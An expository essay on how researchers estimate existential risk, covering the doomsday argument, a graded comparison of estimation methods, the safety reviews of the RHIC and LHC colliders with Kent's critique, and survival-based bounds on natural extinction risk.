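# Methods for studying existential risk: what other fields offer and where they fall short

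## Why existential risk is hard to study, and how borrowed methods are judged

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Nobody has ever observed an existential catastrophe or can stage one as an experiment. To estimate how likely one is, researchers have therefore borrowed methods from fields with more data, including physics, epidemiology, engineering and forecasting research. They disagree about how well those methods work on events without precedent.

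Writers on the subject use three overlapping terms. Extinction risk is the risk that no humans survive. Existential risk also covers outcomes with survivors, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Global catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity recovers, and there is no agreed threshold for how much harm counts. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the possible causes, cites two proposals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it counts as a global catastrophe only under the first definition.

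Existential risk is also hard to define. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves rejects equating existential catastrophe with human extinction, partly because humans will eventually die out whatever anyone does. Bostrom's 2002 definition, still the most common, also includes any outcome that permanently and drastically curtails the potential of intelligent life from Earth. But "potential" is a value-laden word, and Cremer and Kemp (2024) dispute the values behind it in *Democratising Risk*.

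### The research field

People have told stories about the end of the world for millennia, nearly always with survivors or an afterlife. The idea that humanity might die out from natural causes is recent. Beard and Torres (2024) point out in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* that scientists largely denied that any species could go extinct until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. After 1945, physicists began to warn about nuclear weapons, and in the 1980s Carl Sagan and others argued that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter". Most of these scientists studied one threat at a time.

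Beard and Torres date existential risk studies as a unified field from Bostrom's 2002 paper, which treated all such threats as a single class. They distinguish three waves of work. Transhumanists, who hope that technology will help humans overcome their biological limits, dominated the first. The second grew out of longtermism, an ethical view that gives great weight to future generations. The third comes from researchers with ties to disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, who pay more attention to how global systems fail. The waves overlap, and many scholars have worked in more than one.

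The field is still small. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) found 3,437 documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Annual output rose from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. They grouped the documents by shared references and found ten relevant clusters, on subjects from artificial intelligence to food security. The count includes papers that mention the terms in passing or use "existential risk" in an unrelated sense, and it misses the much larger body of work on pandemics, climate or nuclear war that uses neither phrase.

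### What stands in the way

The most obvious obstacle is the lack of past cases. The extinctions of other species are a poor guide to human extinction, because those species did not live in every climate on Earth or organise a response to what was killing them. With new technologies, even identifying the risks is difficult. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, a paper on the most advanced AI systems, argue that an analyst has to list the possible catastrophes before giving any of them a probability, and that nobody can yet complete the list. They also warn against inferring future risks only from past experience, which they call the Lucretius problem. A town might make this mistake by building its flood wall only as high as the worst flood on record.

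Researchers cannot test predictions of existential catastrophe by experiment. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) quotes Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". For the same reason, forecasters get no feedback on their estimates. A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction this century at 1% and one who puts it at 20% can both point only to the fact that humanity has survived so far.

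Existential risk is also hard to study because its causes can combine. ÓhÉigeartaigh finds that most of the hazards in the literature could do enormous damage but would probably not kill everyone on their own. The worse cases involve several at once. In the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, warming, ocean acidification and loss of oxygen reinforced one another. A modern equivalent might be a world so damaged by nuclear war that it could not organise a mission to deflect an asteroid. An analyst who estimates each hazard separately and adds up the results will miss such combinations, and there is no record of how often they arise.

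Finally, an assessment can change the risk it assesses. Rowe and Beard (2018) observe in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that if researchers overestimate a danger, governments may work harder to prevent it and so make it less likely. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have led people to prevent the disaster. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming "business as usual", meaning that people go on reducing the risk about as much as they did when the estimate was made. Beard, Rowe and Fox suspect that this assumption overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better government, though they acknowledge that economic growth could also make global systems more fragile.

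### Two meanings of probability

If a commuter's train ran late on 30 of the last 200 mornings, the frequency probability of a late train, meaning the share of past cases in which the event occurred, is 15%. If it is snowing today, the commuter could instead count only the 10 mornings when it snowed. The train ran late on 6 of those, which gives a frequency of 60%. Both figures come from the same record of the same train, but they use different reference classes, the sets of past cases to which the new one is compared. The record does not determine which class to use.

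A subjective probability states how strongly a person believes that something will happen. The believer starts from a prior, the probability held before seeing the new evidence, and revises it by Bayes' theorem: multiply the prior for each possibility by how probable that possibility makes the evidence, then rescale so that the results add up to one. The commuter's prior for a late train is 15%. Snow fell on 6 of the 30 late mornings (20%) and on 4 of the 170 punctual ones (about 2.4%). The revised probability is therefore

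0.15 × 0.20 ÷ (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.024) ≈ 60%,

the same figure as before. With a good record the two notions agree.

They differ when the railway introduces an entirely new kind of train, for which no frequency exists. The commuter can still form a belief, perhaps from what happened with other new trains, but the result will depend heavily on the starting point and on which earlier trains seem comparable. Estimating the probability of human extinction raises the same problem, since one could compare humanity with mammals in general, with earlier human species, or with technological civilisations, of which we know only one. Rowe and Beard report that almost everyone in the field accepts subjective probabilities because no frequency is available, while some people in public health still prefer frequencies. In most sciences, evidence soon outweighs a researcher's prior, but there is so little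 evidence about human extinction that the prior can determine the answer.

### The doomsday argument

An extreme case is the doomsday argument, which yields a probability of extinction from almost no evidence. Brandon Carter, John Leslie and Richard Gott developed different versions of it.

Gott's version uses only one number, the age of the species. It assumes that the present is a random moment in humanity's total lifespan. There is then a 95% chance that the present falls in the middle 95% of that span, where the fraction already past, *f*, is between 0.025 and 0.975. The time remaining equals the time past multiplied by (1 − *f*)/*f*, so it is between 1/39 and 39 times the time past. For a species 200,000 years old, that range is about 5,100 to 7.8 million years.

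Carter and Leslie's version of the doomsday argument uses birth order and Bayes' theorem. Suppose that the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you are equally likely to be any of them, your chance of having your particular birth rank is a thousand times greater under the smaller total, so the odds on that total should rise a thousandfold. Someone who initially gave early extinction, the smaller total, a probability of 1% should now give it about 91%, without having learned anything about asteroids or bombs. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) stresses that the same reasoning counts against any long future for humanity, including one with widespread interstellar travel.

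Critics dispute nearly every step of the argument. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* replies that a larger humanity also gives you more chances to exist. Multiplying each prior by the number of people in that scenario exactly cancels the factor of a thousand, leaving the original 1%. Whether one's own existence counts as evidence in this way is also disputed. Lampton (2019), in *Doomsday*, concludes that the argument has no predictive power, partly because he sees no justification for treating people in a ranked historical sequence as random draws.

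The result also depends heavily on the choice of reference class, which *The Noonday Argument* describes as the group of observers similar enough to us for the reasoning to hold. If Gott had counted from the first members of the genus *Homo*, some two million years ago, both ends of his range would have been ten times larger. Published results vary accordingly. Beard, Rowe and Fox cite Gott's estimate of a less than 2.5% chance that humanity fails to last another 5,100 years, and another author's estimate of a 20% chance that it fails to last the next century. They still see some use for such arguments as a source of priors, since Bayesian reasoning needs a starting point, but this modest defence doesn't explain why anyone should start from this prior in particular.

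### Ten kinds of method compared

The doomsday argument is one entry in the broadest comparison of methods so far. Beard and colleagues collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard, from supervolcanoes to artificial intelligence, and sorted the ways of producing such claims into ten kinds. A few of the ten were methods that nobody had yet applied to existential risk. They then graded each kind, on a scale from Very Low to High, against four criteria:

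- **Rigour**: how well the method uses the scarce evidence, draws on different kinds of expertise and takes in new information.
- **Uncertainty**: whether it gives a stated degree of confidence, and whether it exposes errors and biases or compounds them.
- **Accessibility**: how much time and expertise a small research group would need.
- **Utility**: whether the results are credible and help people decide what to do about a risk.

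The grades in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods* were as follows. An asterisk marks a grade about which the authors were less sure.

| Method | Where the estimate comes from | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical approaches | General reasoning, such as the doomsday argument | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Past frequencies, or a simple formula | Low | Low | High | Low |
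| Fault trees | A diagram of smaller failures joined by "and" and "or" | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | A web of causes with conditional probabilities | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapted large-scale models | Existing climate, epidemic or asteroid models | High | High | Very Low | High |
| Individual opinion | One person's judgement | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
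| Opinion surveys | The average or median of many judgements | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Weighted aggregation | An average that favours better judges | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | Experts who train, exchange reasons and revise | High/Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | The prices at which people trade on an outcome | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

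Some of the low grades reflect problems specific to existential risk. Weighted aggregation works well in other fields because organisers can test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do better, but they can't test experts this way on human extinction. Prediction markets pay people for being accurate, but a market on human extinction could never pay those who bet that it will happen. When Metaculus, a forecasting platform, posted a question on human extinction, it had to ask users to take part in good faith.

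Adapted large-scale models get the highest grades overall, but few groups in the field have the skill to rework a climate model, and the people who built such models mostly did not have catastrophes in mind. Experts disagree about whether an extreme result is a warning or a sign that the model has broken down. Bayesian networks also get high grades, but when Beard and colleagues wrote, nobody had applied one directly to existential risk.

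Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used a toy model to estimate the chance that laboratory research on enhanced influenza viruses would set off a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, on the other side of the debate, used the same model, which multiplies the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that it then escapes control. Their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, a factor of over ten million. The model made it easy to see where they disagreed but did not help settle who was right, and a reader who saw only one estimate would have had no hint that the other was possible.

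Opinion played a larger part in this literature than any model. Of the 66 sources in the review, 45%, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on the judgement of the author or other people, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Beard and colleagues accept that expert opinion, despite its limits, serves many sciences well, but they object to its careless use. A few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, yet few of the experts who offered estimates showed any sign of such training, and few said how unsure they were. The reviewers attribute this to researchers' concern for their reputations, because admitting doubt makes them look less credible and setting out their reasoning invites others to find mistakes.

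They found no single best method. Every method scored Low or worse on at least one criterion, so they advise researchers to choose one that suits their resources and purpose. Their one strong preference is for wider use of enhanced solicitation, especially the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons and then answer again.

The authors call the framework informal, and the grades are their own judgements, on which the evaluators did not always agree. Nobody could check the grades against outcomes, because the outcomes have not happened. The table therefore offers an informed opinion about which procedures look sound. It is of little help in judging any particular estimate, since a careful survey may well be more useful than a careless Bayesian network.

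### Whether to combine methods, and what the numbers are for

Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel had made a similar comparison in 2013 and drawn a different conclusion. They examined seven methods, several of which structure a single person's judgement. In one, evidential reasoning, the assessor states how much each piece of evidence supports each outcome and leaves the rest of the probability unassigned. For example, humanity's record of adapting to new environments might support a belief of 30% that it will survive the next thousand years and 10% that it will not, leaving 60% unassigned. A formula then combines the contributions of all the evidence. Tonn and Stiefel recommended using several methods together and giving all the results to a panel of experts, who would reflect on them before making an overall judgement.

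Beard and colleagues resist that last step. They fear that a panel would merge quite different perspectives, lose insights and add its own biases, and that the extra cost would deter researchers from doing the studies at all. These concerns are reasonable, but a minister given five incompatible estimates will still combine them somehow, probably with less care than a panel would. Publishing the separate results alongside the panel's judgement would address most of the objection.

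Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied to the review in 2020, in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He welcomed it and added a point about severity. The probability that some event causes an existential catastrophe is a product:

P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂,

where P₁ is the probability that the event occurs and P₂ the probability that, if it does, the harm passes the threshold that defines an existential catastrophe. Suppose, purely for illustration, that nuclear war has a 1% chance of occurring in a given year and a 1 in 20 chance of bringing down civilisation if it occurs. The annual risk of collapse from nuclear war is then 1 in 2,000. If the threshold is extinction, P₁ stays the same and P₂ shrinks, perhaps enormously.

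The two factors need different kinds of research. Conventional risk analysis can handle P₁, but P₂ depends on how survivors cope with hunger, cold and the loss of trade, about which much less is known. The review concentrated on the probability of hazards and included claims about events of very different severity, so some of the estimates it compares are closer to P₁ than to the product of P₁ and P₂. It is therefore useful to check which of these an estimate in this field refers to.

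Baum also noticed that the methods scoring well on rigour, uncertainty and utility scored badly on accessibility, since better analysis takes more effort. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) replied in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepting the trade-off but maintaining that the field could easily improve on both counts. That seems right for 2020, when many authors were skipping steps that took almost no effort, such as plainly stating their uncertainty.

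His last point was that the numbers are sometimes unnecessary. A measure that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Quantification matters when it would change a decision, and even then officials often learn more from the analysis behind a figure than from the figure itself. Rowe and Beard had made a related distinction between the uses of an estimate. Weighing a measure's costs against its benefits requires an accurate probability, but choosing between two programmes may only require knowing which risk is larger. People who disagree about nearly everything else can sometimes act together if they accept an upper bound on the risk, even if none of them knows the actual risk.

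## Physics: the safety reviews of particle colliders

Physicists have tried to put an upper bound of this kind on the risk that either of two particle colliders would destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York, collides gold nuclei. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, mostly collides protons, at much higher energies. The physicists had no record of collider catastrophes to consult, but similar collisions had been happening in space for billions of years.

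Public concern about RHIC began in July 1999, when *Scientific American* printed an exchange of letters about whether the collider could create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but he mentioned another speculative danger, which the press then reported. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the affair, recounts that Brookhaven's director then asked Wilczek and three other physicists for a report. The revised version of that report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, considered three ways a collision might go wrong.

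A collision might squeeze matter into a black hole, which would then swallow the planet. It might also disturb empty space. Physicists think that the vacuum can exist in different states, and if ours does not have the lowest energy, a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a lower state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Wilczek raised the third possibility, a "strangelet". Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks, but a strangelet would be a lump of matter that also contains many strange quarks, and it might be more stable. If it had a negative charge, it would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow, perhaps until it had converted the whole Earth.

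The reviewers dismissed black holes at RHIC in a few lines but discussed strangelets, small lumps of strange matter, at much greater length. Even on very generous assumptions, gravity in a collision would have only about 10⁻²² of the strength needed to form a black hole. Strangelets could cause a catastrophe only if strange matter were stable and if the strangelets lasted long enough to matter, were negatively charged and could be made in a collision. The reviewers thought each of these conditions unlikely to hold. Strangelets are cold and fragile and the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace. One model, which the reviewers considered far too generous, gave one dangerous strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions. They expected RHIC to make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

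They were satisfied with these theoretical arguments. But nobody could reliably calculate the properties of strange matter, so they also looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

### Collisions in nature

Cosmic rays are particles, including heavy nuclei, that travel through space at close to the speed of light. Some collide with more energy than any machine can produce. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees used them to assess the risk that collisions could destroy the vacuum. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's had already taken place in the part of the universe from which an effect could have reached us. Since none of these destroyed the vacuum, the chance per collision is unlikely to be much above 1 in 10⁴⁷. Multiplying this by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a bound on the risk of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ over the machine's whole life. That figure is for iron nuclei,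 but gold is much rarer in cosmic rays, so fewer natural gold-gold collisions have occurred and the bound for gold is weaker, at 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

To assess the risk from strangelets, the reviewers looked at the Moon. It has no atmosphere to shield it, and iron nuclei from space have struck the iron in its surface some 10²⁸ times in its history. If any of these collisions had produced a dangerous strangelet, it would have converted the Moon into strange matter.

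A difference in speed complicates this argument. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the products may be nearly at rest. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the products fly onward at enormous speed, and a fragile strangelet would probably break up before it could stop and start absorbing nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues therefore assumed that only about one in a million would survive. They then calculated four bounds on the probability of a catastrophe over RHIC's lifetime, depending on which natural collisions they counted as equivalent to RHIC's.

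| Collisions on the Moon | Bound on the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Iron with iron, at energies below RHIC's | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron with iron, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold and similar nuclei with iron, below RHIC's energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gold and similar nuclei with iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 |

A bound of 1 is uninformative. The more closely natural collisions resemble those at RHIC, the rarer they are and the less the Moon's survival proves. The reviewers preferred the first row because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and considered iron heavy enough to stand in for gold. Both views are reasonable but theoretical, and the purpose of looking at the Moon was to rely less on theory.

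Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to avoid the problem of speed. They assumed the worst case, in which collisions make strangelets only at rest relative to the colliding pair, so that none would survive on the Moon. They then considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in deep space. Such collisions are rare, but space is large and old enough for them to have occurred. A slow strangelet produced this way would drift with the surrounding gas until the gas collapsed into a star, and would then consume the star in an explosion resembling a supernova.

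Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. If the chance of making a dangerous strangelet were above 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, they would see noticeably more. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the risk over ten years is below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million. If a strangelet took much longer to consume a star, the light would be harder to notice and the bound would rise to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

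This argument also has a gap. Suppose a strangelet lasts longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form. In space it would decay harmlessly, but at RHIC it would have time to come to rest in the surrounding material and begin to grow. The Moon argument covers short-lived strangelets and the star argument covers strangelets made at rest, but neither covers a strangelet that is both. Jaffe and colleagues found this combination highly contrived, and they correctly pointed out that finding a gap in a bound does not make a catastrophe more likely. Still, they conceded that no wholly satisfactory bound could be derived from observation alone.

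### Kent's critique

The physicist Adrian Kent accepted that the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets was generally convincing, but he disputed the claim that the observational bounds were reassuring by themselves. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he listed ways the bounds might fail, including some new ones. In a longer paper, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he asked what the bounds would mean even if they were sound.

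A risk bound is a value that the risk is argued not to exceed, not an estimate of the risk. The two RHIC papers are equally consistent with a true risk of exactly zero, which current theory implies, and with a risk as high as the bound. Kent proposed judging whether a bound is good enough on its own by asking whether we would go ahead if we knew that the risk was equal to it.

The RHIC bounds look poor by that test. Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸, multiplied by a world population of six billion, allows up to 120 expected deaths. The weakest of the usable Moon bounds, 10⁻⁵, allows up to 60,000. Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and standard risk analysis treats a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that multiplying the bound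 by the world's population was "absurd". The result would be absurd as a forecast, but it is a sensible measure of how much danger the argument has failed to exclude.

Physicists had misread their own bounds. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years because, if the risk were at their bound, the machine would take that long on average to make one dangerous strangelet. But at that level of risk, the chance of destroying the Earth within that time would be about 63%. The first version of the Brookhaven report described a bound of roughly 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

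In a note added in 2015, Kent suggested how such a mistake might have happened. Suppose RHIC were almost certain to cause a catastrophe. On the report's most cautious assumptions, cosmic rays would then have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or effectively zero. Its survival therefore looks like overwhelming evidence of safety. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would fall to one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would rise to e⁻¹, or about 37%. The Moon's survival thus rules out a near-certain catastrophe but not a 1 in 10,000 risk, which would still be intolerable.

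The reviewers withdrew the reassuring descriptions after Kent criticised them, and in their revised version they declined to say what bound would be acceptable. Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response but not an adequate public one. He understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

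Nobody had settled how small a bound on the risk must be. Kent derived one limit from British rules on nuclear waste, under which the yearly risk of an accident that kills about five people must not exceed one in a million. Applying that rule consistently to the death of everyone would require a risk far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and counting the lives of future generations would lower the limit to about 10⁻²². Some people at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test", under which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, roughly 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent objected that the existence of an unavoidable risk does not justify adding an avoidable one. Dar and colleagues' main bound, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, narrowly fails the asteroid test and exceeds Kent's first limit by a factor of two million.

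An older threshold was also poorly founded. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have cancelled the first bomb test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere or oceans had been above three in a million. Kent could not find any calculation that might have produced that number. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, let Kent know that Compton had probably made it up.

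### Black holes at the LHC

The 1999 reviewers expected black holes to remain out of reach of colliders for the foreseeable future. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC, then under construction, might produce them if, as some theories propose, space has extra dimensions, too small to notice, in which gravity becomes much stronger at short distances. According to Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2003 CERN report argued that any such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, the process by which black holes are thought to lose energy. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.

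*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), the resulting CERN review, calculated that cosmic rays have already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and 10³¹ in the visible universe. This cosmic-ray argument does not settle the matter by itself, again because of differences in speed. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, while some of those made by the LHC might be slow enough to stay.

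Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, replied with several arguments, each of which applies if the previous one fails. They first argued that a black hole formed from ordinary particles would decay, because it has no property that would prevent it from turning back into such particles, and in quantum mechanics anything that can decay does. This argument does not depend on the details of Hawking's calculation. They expected the black hole to last around 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

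If the black holes were stable, most would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that form them are charged. Charged objects lose energy as they pass through matter, so the Earth or the Sun would have stopped the ones made by cosmic rays. Both have survived this for billions of years, so a danger remains only if black holes are stable and also shed their charge. That would be odd, because the process that removes the charge relies on much the same physics as the Hawking radiation that would make them evaporate.

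Giddings and Mangano then assumed that this odd combination was true and calculated how fast a stable, neutral black hole would grow inside the Earth. The answer depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its familiar strength. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer to become dangerous than the Sun's remaining lifetime. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have produced similar black holes in white dwarfs, which are dead stars dense enough to stop them, and the black holes would have destroyed the stars within at most about 80 million years. But astronomers observe white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies at every distance. At each uncertain step they chose the less favourable assumption, with the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the star.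 They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

This is a much stronger case than the one for RHIC, and if one part of it fails, another is more likely to apply. If physicists are wrong about Hawking radiation, they are probably also wrong about black holes losing their charge, and the survival of the Earth and Sun rules out charged black holes.

By 2008 physicists also had better evidence on strangelets. Dar and colleagues had warned that their bound would be some 50,000 times weaker for the LHC's collisions of lead nuclei, because cosmic rays of matching energy are much rarer. RHIC had since run, and Ellis and colleagues reported that the particles it produced matched a simple model of emission from a hot furnace, in which strangelets should be even less likely at the LHC than at RHIC. Collisions of copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, also fitted the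 model, which supported using iron in the Moon argument. The data filled a gap, but physicists obtained them by running the machine whose safety had been in question. Johnson describes a similar problem with Hawking radiation, which had no experimental confirmation and which the LHC itself might test.

Each more powerful collider needs a new safety analysis. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, analyzed a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. They again used evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars to rule out charged stable black holes.

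### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these conclusions hold only if the reasoning behind them is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this truism into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report gives only P(X|A). The second term covers argument failure, the possibility that the theory, model or calculation behind a probability is wrong.

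As an illustration, suppose that a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. You think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report had said 10%, the same doubts would have made almost no difference, so the problem is specific to very small probabilities. Nor does a claim of impossibility escape it. Such a claim means that P(X|A) is zero, and P(X) can still be positive.

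Ord and colleagues gathered what evidence they could find on how often scientific arguments fail. A study of a large biomedical database found that journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital medication records, where a mistake can kill, contain the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

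None of these figures applies directly to particle physics. Most come from medicine, and a rounding error seldom reverses a conclusion. But many flawed papers are never retracted, and physics has had serious failures too. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the yield from one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old at a time when no theory included radioactivity, which heats the planet from within.

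The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety case had ignored the fact that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' safety argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far more than the 2 × 10⁻⁸ bound it placed on the risk of catastrophe.

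### How much the formula can tell us

An obvious objection is that the result depends heavily on P(X|not A), which is itself a guess. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is one in ten, the total in the example rises to one in 10,000. If it is one in a billion, the total stays at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to use for the LHC.

"Probing the Improbable" tries to get around this by working backwards from an acceptable loss. Suppose, for illustration, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the total risk would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if it is flawed, must be below 0.15%. The paper calls it overly bold to assume so low a value without a substantive argument,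 and concludes that the existing safety report should not be the last word.

However, P(X|not A) may be low. It is the probability that you would give to a catastrophe if you learned that the argument contained a serious flaw but not what the flaw was, and most flaws would leave the conclusion true. A mistake about white dwarfs, for example, would not make extra dimensions exist or black holes stable. Giddings and Mangano list several unlikely things that would all have to be true before their astronomical calculations mattered, and this list at least begins the argument that Ord and colleagues asked for. But the list relies on physicists' judgement of what is unlikely, so any estimate of P(X|not A) based on it still rests on subjective probabilities and very little evidence.

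The formula therefore shows that nobody should accept a figure like one in a billion merely because a sound-looking calculation produced it, but it doesn't show that the risk from the LHC was one in a million, or any other number. Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

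They argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. No plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel. Colliders are different because physicists had described specific mechanisms for disaster, however speculative.

The most useful remedy is a second argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first. If two fully independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, both will fail only one time in a million. But complete independence is rare. Kent noted that the observational bounds for RHIC relied on some of the same theory as the arguments they were meant to support. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and checking whether a method correctly predicts smaller,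 more common accidents. They suggest having one team assess the risk while a "red team" tries to demonstrate a danger, with each criticising the other's results.

CERN's review had five authors, four of whom worked in its theory division, and one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had co-written the paper that the review's treatment of black holes relied on. Johnson describes how CERN deliberately moved away from probabilities after the trouble over RHIC. CERN's chief scientific officer told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that officials had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero rather than very small. When Martin Rees put the risk at no more than 1 in 50 million, John Ellis, a CERN theorist and co-author of the review, obtained a statement from Rees that he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk.

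The physicists had a fair reason for not giving a number, since the public readily mistakes a bound for an estimate. But without one, outsiders could not assess whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Johnson doubts that judges could settle that by calculation anyway, and proposes that they instead examine what the assessors stand to lose if the experiment is cancelled and how many judgement calls their argument contains. A long chain of reasoning leaves more room for bias, even when every author is honest.

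## Statistics: how far humanity's survival so far bounds natural risk

The cosmic-ray arguments about colliders relied on the fact that the Earth and the Moon still exist. Humanity's survival supports a similar argument. Our species has lived with asteroids, volcanoes and disease for at least 200,000 years, so the yearly chance that natural hazards will wipe it out cannot be very high. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated how high it could be. They did not need a list of hazards, because humanity has also survived the ones nobody has identified.

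### Deriving the bound

Suppose that the risk of natural extinction is the same every year, and call it *m*. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − *m*, and the chance of surviving *T* years is

(1 − *m*)ᵀ.

If *m* were large, 200,000 years of survival would be an astonishing piece of luck. To turn this into a bound, choose a survival chance *s* that seems too small to believe and find the *m* that produces it. For small risks the answer is very nearly

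*m* ≈ ln(1/*s*) ÷ *T*.

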